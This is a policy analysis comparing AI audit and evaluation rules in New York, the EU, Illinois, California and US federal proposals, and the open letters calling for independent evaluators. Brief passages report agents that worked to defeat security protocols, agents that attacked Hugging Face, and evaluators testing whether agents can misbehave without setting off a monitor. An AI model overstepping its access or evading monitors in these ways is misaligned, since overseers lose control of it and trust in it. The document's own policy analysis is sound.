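Local Law 144 forbids New York City employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The law defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", which must include testing for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity. Under the city's rule, auditors must measure disparate impact by the impact ratio and calculate it for combined groups, such as Hispanic women. The definition does not cover age or disability, so an auditor could follow the rule exactly and miss the kind of age discrimination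 that applicants have alleged against Workday.

An auditor isn't independent if it helped to build, sell or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. An auditor may charge for the audit and doesn't need a licence.

The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of use without an audit is a separate violation, so a year of daily use could in theory cost more than $500,000. Employers can be fined for skipping the audit or the notices, but not for a low ratio.

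### The record of Local Law 144

The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than one in twenty, and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Each employer decides whether the law covers its software, and can conclude that it doesn't if its recruiters treat the score as one of several equal factors. Outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. Those tools may have been fair, but employers with low ratios also had the most reason not to publish them.

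Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. They blamed industry lobbying for narrowing the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and the interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem was, but the complaint about the definition fits what the students found.

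The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. This is stronger evidence than the students' count because both sets of officials reviewed the same companies.

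The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department.

### Platform audits and conformity assessments in Europe

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor judges whether the company complied with its duties under the Act and, as Solarova and colleagues note, with any voluntary codes of conduct it has joined. One duty is to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include illegal content, harm to minors and violations of fundamental rights. An auditor may therefore have to consider discrimination, but mainly by examining how the platform managed the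 risk. Unlike New York's law, Article 37 doesn't require the auditor to compare groups.

The auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor's opinion must be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform sends the report to the European Commission and publishes it without the confidential parts. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act.

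The EU's detailed audit rules require relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence, much as the accountants' framework does. Solarova and colleagues point out that the rules do not specify how much evidence is enough or define phrases such as "plain and intelligible language". This helps explain why EY and KPMG tested the same duties so differently.

The EU's AI Act uses another term, "conformity assessment", which comes from product safety law. This is the process of showing that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, usually does the assessment itself, without an outside assessor.

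The EU AI Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, including employment, education and access to public benefits, the provider checks its own quality system and technical documents and then signs a declaration. In the eighth, biometrics, the provider may need an assessment by a "notified body", an outside organisation that a government has approved, but a provider that fully applies the EU's harmonised standards can choose to assess itself. The Act separately covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which follows the rules for those products and often requires an outside assessment.

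The vendor of a hiring tool can therefore complete a conformity assessment without showing the tool to an outside auditor. It must register the tool in a public database but needn't publish the assessment. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, though the high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. Such an assessment could count as an audit under Birhane and colleagues' definition if an in-house team separate from the builders did it, but not under Brundage and colleagues' definition, which requires a third party.

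### Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is the closest frontier counterpart to Local Law 144 because it also requires an outside audit every year. The auditor examines a company, largely against the company's own safety plan. The auditor must also sign the conclusion, according to the Malackowskis' article in The Korea Times.

The requirement to work consistently with "generally accepted auditing standards" is odd because American accountants normally use that phrase for their rules on auditing financial statements, and they have separate attestation standards for other subjects. An auditor in Illinois can borrow general principles, such as planning the work and gathering enough evidence, but the financial rules don't cover how to judge whether a developer tested a model for hacking ability as promised.

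The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require an independent organisation to determine whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at acceptable levels, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A developer that promises to test its models once a year and does so could pass the audit in Illinois, but an auditor under the FRONTIER Act could find that once a year is not often enough. That auditor would need a way to decide what level of risk is acceptable, a decision that Khlaaf and West think society should make. The bill would also require developers to publish reports on their models and disclose safety incidents. It was still before Congress in mid-September 2026.

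### Disclosure laws and the EU's code of practice

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also called SB 53, doesn't require an audit. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the audit requirement in response to opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the resulting approach, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains, companies design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, and government bodies can then check their claims.

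A large developer's published framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The company could apparently comply by writing that it uses none. It must also send the state its assessments of catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, but the California Legislature exempted these assessments from the public records law. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

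New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and also relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. Neither law requires an outside party to sign a conclusion about a developer.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to what frontier evaluators do, though it uses the term "independent external evaluators" instead of "auditors". Developers that sign the code agree to have qualified outsiders test their riskiest models. They may skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The code specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination isn't on that list, although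 developers must also consider risks to fundamental rights.

Signatories also agree to give some outside evaluators free access to their models after release, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow set conditions. This is some of the protection that uninvited auditors want. Signatories publish a summary of their safety reports only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. A developer that chooses not to sign must show in another way that it meets the AI Act, which allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

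### California's "covered AI audit"

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Both regulate a "covered AI audit". The final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company has set up for its AI and that are "necessary for compliance with state law". SB 813 expressly doesn't require a company to be audited before it develops or uses AI.

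AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also sets the contents of the auditor's report:

1. The scope and objectives of the audit.
2. The results and the documents that support them.
3. Where appropriate, measures that would fix each deficiency.
4. Whether the company followed its own safety standards, so far as the audit covers them.
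5. The limits of the audit, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any gaps in access or evidence.
6. A signed statement that the audit met the law's requirements.

The fifth item would have been useful to anyone who read HireVue's announcement about its audit. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the company, which doesn't have to publish it, so a job applicant may never see what the auditor found. The state will publish information about auditors and accept reports of misconduct.

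The law lets the company pay the auditor a reasonable fee but bars interests and relationships likely to impair independence. Auditors can't review their own work or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months. The final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job at the company only during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards.

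Licensed accountants satisfy the rules on independence and most of the rules on reports by following their own professional standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Other auditors who break the law can lose their registration, and the state can refer them to the attorney general.

SB 813 adds a voluntary status for auditors, "independent verification organization". The state will award it to auditors who have shown expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in choosing how to measure those risks. These auditors may charge market rates, but their payment can't depend on the result. The state can withdraw the status for poor work, conflicts of interest or weak cybersecurity.

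### Whether the definition covers both meanings

A check on whether a developer followed its safety framework fits the definition of a covered AI audit well. SB 53 requires large developers to write and follow such a framework, so the controls that implement it are necessary for compliance with state law.

A dangerous-capability evaluation, such as AISI's test of Mythos Preview, probably isn't a covered AI audit by itself, because it measures a model rather than a company's controls.

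Whether an audit of hiring software meets the definition depends on what "necessary" means. California forbids employment discrimination, including through automated systems, but doesn't prescribe a procedure for preventing it. If a control is "necessary" only when a law specifically requires it, an employer's bias-testing procedure falls outside the definition. If a control is "necessary" when the employer needs it in practice to avoid breaking the law, the procedure is included. Even then, an auditor who only calculates impact ratios is examining results rather than controls, and the ratios would only be evidence that a control had failed.

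Earlier drafts covered both communities more clearly. In 2025, a covered audit was one that a state statute required an independent third party to do, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*. By June 2026, SB 813 had a two-part definition, according to the same committee's *SB 813* (2026). The first part was a check on whether an AI system complied with state law, which would have included discrimination law. The second was an assessment against an "advanced safety standard", which could have included tests for dangerous capabilities and would have covered whether the level of risk was appropriate for the "affected populations".

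According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a later version of the bill focused on minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability and security. Legislators then replaced those requirements with internal controls, which moved the definition of an audit towards accounting and away from what either algorithmic-accountability or frontier-safety groups usually do.

The narrower wording helps algorithmic-accountability researchers because AB 1405 bans unregistered people from conducting covered audits, not just from selling them. If a covered audit were any check on whether an AI system complied with state law, an academic repeating Gender Shades on a hiring product might have to register first. The ban probably doesn't apply to someone who tests a product from outside, because they aren't assessing the company's internal controls.

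The disadvantage is that a firm whose work falls outside the definition can still sell it as an "AI audit". Mondaq, which published a law firm's guide to the new rules, describes registration as mandatory for "all AI auditors", but the ban applies only to those who do covered audits.

The verification organizations bring back part of what frontier-safety groups mean by an audit, since their expertise is in assessing risk. The text defines such an organization as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, but then awkwardly says the organization doesn't have to audit compliance with state law. The state must also judge applicants on their ability to assess a model "in operation", so it is unclear how much weight pre-release testing should get.

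These definitions don't exclude discrimination as a risk, but people who know about it may have less say than under the June draft, which would have created a commission with seats for civil society and workers. The final law gives the commission's role to a state agency. The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, while the agency consults civil-society and labour groups "as appropriate".

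### Legal protection for audited companies

SB 813 originally offered companies much more legal protection than the final law does. In an early version, a developer sued over injury or property damage could use certification as an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the claimant proves the harm. Under the next version, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit done to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from AI.

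This removes most of what Scholl objected to in Fathom's proposal. A court must weigh the audit alongside everything else, and Mondaq suggests that it may count in the company's favour. But the clause refers only to whether an audit took place, so a claimant could cite an audit that found a serious problem and argue that the company had ignored it.

The clause also covers harm from using AI, so an employer could cite an audit when a rejected applicant sues. The audit would probably help less than in a negligence case. A hospital suing a developer for negligence has to show that the developer was careless, and an audit is directly relevant to that. In a disparate-impact case, an employer can't rebut the claim that its tool excluded too many women by showing that it was careful and meant well.

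### The September order and the November recommendations

Newsom moved up some of the deadlines nine days after signing the laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives frontier-safety reasons for the change, including apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI, and agents that had worked to defeat security protocols. The state must now publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and open the auditor registry during 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

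The order also called for a group of experts to advise on whether verification organizations should work on site at frontier developers and check their safety frameworks. The resulting November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends compulsory testing and verification during training, development and deployment, which goes well beyond the September laws.

According to the summary of the report in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would set the standards and licensed organizations would turn them into tests. These organizations would need sufficient access to the models and would give regulators their unredacted findings. State officials could order an immediate shutdown on compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, and the developer could challenge the order in court.

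The report also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies hire their own. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes METR's Rif Saurous, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Under the plan, the state could revoke the licence of an organization that lacked independence or technical skill.

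The sources differ on which companies the plan covers. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to standards for "all AI companies", whereas UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models. The plan would cover a vendor of hiring software only under the first description, and even then the recommendations focus on catastrophic harm.

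None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the National Law Review, the companies commit to four layers of checks. They run internal controls on their models' capabilities and behavior, and an internal team tests those controls. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

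Because the wording is "auditor or evaluator", a company could choose either an accounting firm or an organisation like METR. An accounting firm could confirm that an alarm goes to the right team whenever a monitor flags an agent. An evaluator like METR could try to make an agent misbehave without setting off the monitor. Both would be assessing whether detection works as intended, but only the evaluator would be likely to discover an attack that the monitor misses.

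The Accord names hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways. It sets no qualifications, test methods or independence rules, and doesn't require publication. It has no penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

### The definitions compared

| | What someone examines | Standard | Who examines it | Disclosure and penalty |
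|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYC Local Law 144 | A hiring tool's results | Prescribed ratios, no pass mark | Independent auditor | Public summary; up to $1,500 per violation |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | A large platform's compliance | The Act and codes the platform has joined | Independent auditor | Public report with redactions; up to 6% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A system and its provider's quality controls | The Act's requirements | Usually the provider | Public registration; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
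| Illinois SB 315 | A frontier developer's conduct | Its own safety plan | Third party with no shared financial interest | Signed audit result |
| California SB 53 | No audit required | The developer's published framework | The developer, with any outside help it chooses | Public framework; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | The developer's published framework | The developer | Public framework; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
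| EU code of practice | A general-purpose model | Risk criteria set by the developer | Outside evaluator, with exceptions | Summary where needed; AI Act fines |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A developer's safety protocols | Acceptable catastrophic risk | Independent organisation | Public reports on models |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Internal controls | State law | Registered auditor, if the company wants an audit | Report to the company; auditor can lose registration |
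| White House Accord | Internal controls | Whether they work as intended | "Auditor or evaluator" | No publication duty or penalty |

Suppose a New York City employer screens applicants with a tool built on a general-purpose model whose developer is subject to the Illinois law. Each year, the employer's auditor calculates impact ratios and the developer's auditor checks the developer's safety plan. A month after both audits, the developer updates the model, and the new version gives lower scores to CVs with career breaks.

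The employer's next audit may find a gap between men and women, but its auditor has no right to examine the model. The developer's auditor could examine the company but doesn't have to look for discrimination unless the safety plan mentions it. Employers in other cities may use the same model without any audit. No law in the table clearly requires an outsider to test the model for discrimination.

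## What joint calls for independent audits leave unsettled

Although no law clearly covers both kinds of audit, people from both communities have signed the same demands. On 18 September 2026, six days after Anthropic's chief executive proposed embedded evaluators, more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns of catastrophe from AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Joy Buolamwini of Gender Shades also signed, along with Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, and Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group. By October the letter had more than 200 signatories, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

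### Five conditions for embedded evaluators

The signatories want every frontier AI company to let outsiders assess its models, its practices from training to safeguards, and any significant incident of real-world harm. They set five minimum conditions:

| Condition | What the signatories ask for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Full editorial control; no company ownership, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on the findings | Whether the company may pay a fixed fee |
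| Different viewpoints | Several evaluation organisations covering a range of priority risks, free to say where they disagree | Who chooses the risks |
| Transparency | Public methods, findings and terms, direct contact with the company's board, and narrow redactions | Who settles a dispute over a redaction |
| Protection from retaliation | Safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report | Who provides the funding |
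| Access | The same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including one-on-one conversations | What to do when the evidence is in customers' data, which is exempt |

These terms are stricter than some that companies later agreed to. OpenAI's power to approve which employees Apollo interviews, for example, hardly fits with "candid and direct" conversations with relevant staff. But the terms still let a company redact evidence to protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, and Anthropic could argue that this covers most of what it removed from METR's study of its research speed.

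The letter contains no criteria for judging a result. An evaluator could have everything on the list and still have no agreed basis for calling a model too dangerous to release or too biased to screen job applicants.

The five conditions also don't require anyone to act on the findings. Evaluators would be able to speak to the board without management filtering what they say, which is useful if managers have ignored a warning, but the board could still approve the release.

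People harmed by AI would have no role in the process. Evaluators would investigate incidents that hurt them, but these people couldn't help choose the questions, comment on a draft or demand a reply. The second condition calls for differing viewpoints, but from organisations with "deep relevant technical expertise", which would exclude most groups of job applicants or benefit claimants.

Discrimination could count as a priority risk, but the letter's other terms make it hard to investigate. The letter covers frontier companies, not the employers that use their models, and its exemption for customer data excludes the records an auditor would need to calculate an impact ratio. Giving auditors the same access as staff who do comparable work also doesn't help if the company has no staff studying discrimination.

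### The 2024 safe-harbor letter

An earlier open letter, *A Safe Harbor for Independent AI Evaluation* (2024), addressed a different risk, that researchers who tested chatbots and image generators without permission could be sued or lose their accounts for breaking the terms of use. The signatories asked AI companies for two protections. A legal safe harbor would shield good-faith research that followed the usual rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, with independent reviewers helping to decide who qualified.

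The two letters treat editorial control and access in nearly opposite ways. Researchers under the 2024 proposal would have controlled what they published because they had no contract with the company, but they would have seen little more than an ordinary customer sees. The embedded evaluators proposed in 2026 would see far more, so they would need a contract that protects their right to publish. The 2024 proposal would also have reduced the company's power to pick its critics, while the 2026 letter sets conditions for who may be an evaluator but lets the company choose among those who qualify.

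Protection from retaliation is central to both letters, but each would protect different people. Someone repeating the Gender Shades study on a chatbot would benefit from the 2024 proposal but not directly from the 2026 conditions. The 2026 signatories call embedded evaluation a complement to broader access for independent researchers, so they weren't rejecting the earlier demand. Neither letter sets a standard for judging results, gives affected people a role, or requires anyone to fix the problems researchers find.

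### Who supported California's auditor bills

Legislation is a harder test of agreement than an open letter, because groups must take a position on particular words. AB 1405 created California's registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 created the voluntary status of independent verification organization. Legislative committees recorded these positions on earlier versions:

| Bill | Supporters | Opponents |
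|---|---|---|
| AB 1405, 2025 | California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Action, Transparency Coalition | Business Software Alliance, California Chamber of Commerce, Computer and Communications Industry Association, TechCA, TechNet |
| SB 813, April 2025, with a legal shield for certified AI | Fathom (the sponsor) and 21 individuals | CITED, TechEquity Action, Children's Advocacy Institute, Consumer Attorneys of California, California Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress, TechNet |
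| SB 813, July 2026, with a standards commission | Fathom, Alliance for Secure AI, Transparency Coalition, Children Now, Mothers Against Media Addiction, Oakland Privacy, Eticas, Omidyar Network, Little Hoover Commission, Meridian Governance, four academics; Encode and the Secure AI Project if amended | TechNet, Valley Industry and Commerce Association; California Chamber of Commerce unless amended |

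TechEquity Action, which campaigns for technology to benefit everyone equitably, made the clearest algorithmic-accountability case for AB 1405. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) quotes the group's argument that audits can reduce bias and might have caught faulty systems before they denied people unemployment benefits or health insurance. Oakland Privacy's reason was more practical, that companies facing new rules on risk assessment would need to find qualified auditors. CITED wanted basic ethical rules for AI auditing, which had almost none, and called them a starting point, according to CalMatters.

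CITED and TechEquity Action opposed SB 813 in the same year. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), they mainly objected to the legal shield. They gave the example of an armed drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. If a private body had certified the AI, its developer would escape liability unless it had intended to hit the plane. They also objected to giving government authority to private certifiers. Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards, and should remain free to find the standards inadequate. The final law is close to that position, because it treats an audit as relevant evidence that doesn't decide the case.

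By July 2026 the bill no longer included the shield, and these groups were no longer listed as opponents, though they hadn't joined the supporters. The new supporters included AI safety, privacy and children's groups, along with Eticas, the algorithm-auditing organisation founded by Galdón-Clavell. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the Alliance for Secure AI's complaint that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI. The Alliance also liked the idea of a commission that could update its standards, rather than having them fixed in statute. Encode, an AI policy group, wanted the Legislature to appoint some of the commissioners, and the bill's author agreed.

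Industry groups objected to both bills. The Business Software Alliance said AI auditing lacked standards, rules of professional conduct and resources, and suggested impact assessments instead, which companies often do themselves. But when SB 813 offered a way to produce standards, TechNet warned that California's standards would conflict with other states'. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about health care, finance, transport and the other fields they would have to cover. These objections are consistent if the industry wants international bodies to write the standards, as TechNet had said in 2025. But until those standards exist, accepting the objections would leave companies with no duty to be audited.

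No union appears on any of these lists. CalMatters (2025) reported that unions, including the California Nurses Association, instead backed AB 1018, which would require developers of systems used for consequential decisions, such as hiring, to use independent auditors. AB 1018 is therefore much closer than AB 1405 or SB 813 to the deployment audit that algorithmic-accountability groups want. Legislative staff estimated that the bill could cost public agencies and courts hundreds of millions of dollars, and as of July 2026 the Senate had yet to vote on it.

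### Three readings of the agreement

Bogen's warning about frontier models and classifiers suggests that members of the two communities may agree on independent audits only because each community can take "audit" to mean its own project. If so, support should fall once someone specifies what the auditor will examine and for which harm.

The September letter doesn't fit this hypothesis neatly because it never uses the word "audit". It refers to evaluators and assessments instead. Its phrases "AI risks" and "real-world harm" are still ambiguous, though, since one reader could take them to mean a cyberattack and another a biased hiring tool. There are at least three possible explanations for why both groups signed.

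The signatories may really agree on procedure and want the same protections for any auditor, whatever the auditor is looking for. The best evidence would be their willingness to apply the five conditions to kinds of audit they don't do themselves. For instance, Kokotajlo would have to want editorial control for someone auditing a hiring vendor, and Buolamwini would have to want it for someone testing whether a model helps make weapons.

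There is already some evidence of this kind. In 2022 Buolamwini and her co-authors recommended independent audits and public disclosure of the main findings, and the 2026 letter includes both. A 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, named "dangerous capabilities in a foundation model" and "discriminatory impact in hiring" in the same sentence. The agency expected the two to need different criteria but thought much of the procedure could be shared. It recommended common guidelines for audits and wanted all auditors to disclose their methods and how they had stayed independent.

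Joint calls may be a compromise between people who know they disagree about criteria and have decided to leave the argument for later. If so, contested provisions should disappear as a proposal gains support, and the dispute should return when somebody has to write the standard. Buolamwini's other 2022 recommendations included clear standards and a role for the people most likely to be harmed. The 2026 letter has neither, which fits this explanation.

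California is an even better example. Legislators removed the standards commission from SB 813 before it became law, and working groups will instead help a state agency identify standards, according to CalMatters' legislative record. The Senate passed an earlier version 31 to 7 in January and the final one 39 to 0, and the Assembly vote was 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. Removing the commission, the hard part of the bill, probably won votes, although OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between the two Senate votes, and that alone may have persuaded some legislators.

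What happened to other bills also supports this reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists audit requirements that legislators removed from bills on catastrophic risk, biased AI in health care, and companion chatbots. As of July 2026, no bill requiring an independent audit of AI had become law in California. Legislators had agreed on a registry of auditors, but not yet on requiring any company that concerns either community to hire one.

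The same pattern may be appearing among governments. Finland's foreign ministry told Jefferson Public Radio that nearly 30 countries support a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT thinks an international framework for such evaluations will be very hard to create until the United States has its own framework.

Supporters of a joint call may not have noticed that they mean different things by "audit." Evidence of this confusion would be supporters who are surprised to learn what they endorsed, or who withdraw once someone explains it. Bogen warned that this could happen but gave no specific case.

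The people who signed the letter or lobbied on the bills were probably not confused about what "audit" means. Bogen signed 16 months after publicly explaining the ambiguity, and CITED supported one auditor bill while opposing the other in the same month. Confusion is more plausible among everyone else. Jefferson Public Radio described the letter as a call for standards for evaluators in one place and for auditors in another. It also reported a survey in which about three in four Californians wanted the government to require testing of advanced AI models, but respondents could have had almost any harm in mind. When the legislators behind the two bills announced their partnership in a California State Senate press release, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised standards to "protect our communities from AI harms", which voters could interpret just as freely.

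A researcher could test whether the letter reflects confusion, compromise or agreement on procedure by asking each signatory separately whether an embedded evaluator at OpenAI must check how its models score job applicants. Different answers would suggest confusion if each signatory assumed the others agreed, or compromise if they knew they disagreed and signed anyway. If they said that the letter doesn't cover the question but that an auditor who did examine hiring should get the same protections, that would suggest agreement on procedure. For now, agreement on procedure is the best explanation for the letter, and compromise is the best explanation for the California laws.

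### Convergence on mental health

The two communities have moved closer on harm to users' mental health. Brundage and colleagues' frontier audits would cover emotional dependence on AI and encouragement of self-harm. The AI Evaluator Forum cites a mental-health evaluation by Transluce and METR's report on risks from agents inside AI companies as early uses of AEF-1, its standard for agreements between evaluators and developers. The same contract terms can therefore serve studies of distressed users and of models that might escape their developers' control.

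In July 2026 California was considering two bills that would require annual independent audits of companion chatbots and have the attorney general set professional standards for the auditors. These audits would examine a product in use for harm to identifiable people, even when the product runs on a general-purpose model. That may be why groups such as Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Alliance for Secure AI came to support the same version of SB 813.

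CDT's 2026 guidelines for policymakers go further towards combining the two traditions. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues say that evaluating AI models properly requires experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, biased outputs and physical safety, and that audits should also examine the incentives inside AI companies. Jefferson Public Radio reports their warning that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent audits done for show. They could both be right, since detailed requirements make an audit harder to fake but also let a company see exactly where it can stop. They would still need to decide what a company must do after a bad result.

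Discrimination is mostly outside this common ground. In June 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Nothing on his list, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, concerns discrimination. Brundage and colleagues don't name it among their examples either.

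The difference in method probably explains part of this. An evaluator can pose as a suicidal user and read the model's reply, much as frontier testers already check whether a model will help with weapons or hacking. One reply rarely shows discrimination, and the best evidence of it is in employers' records.

But an embedded evaluator could at least test a model with paired CVs, which requires no customer data and much less access than the September signatories asked for. The five conditions allow such a test but don't require one.
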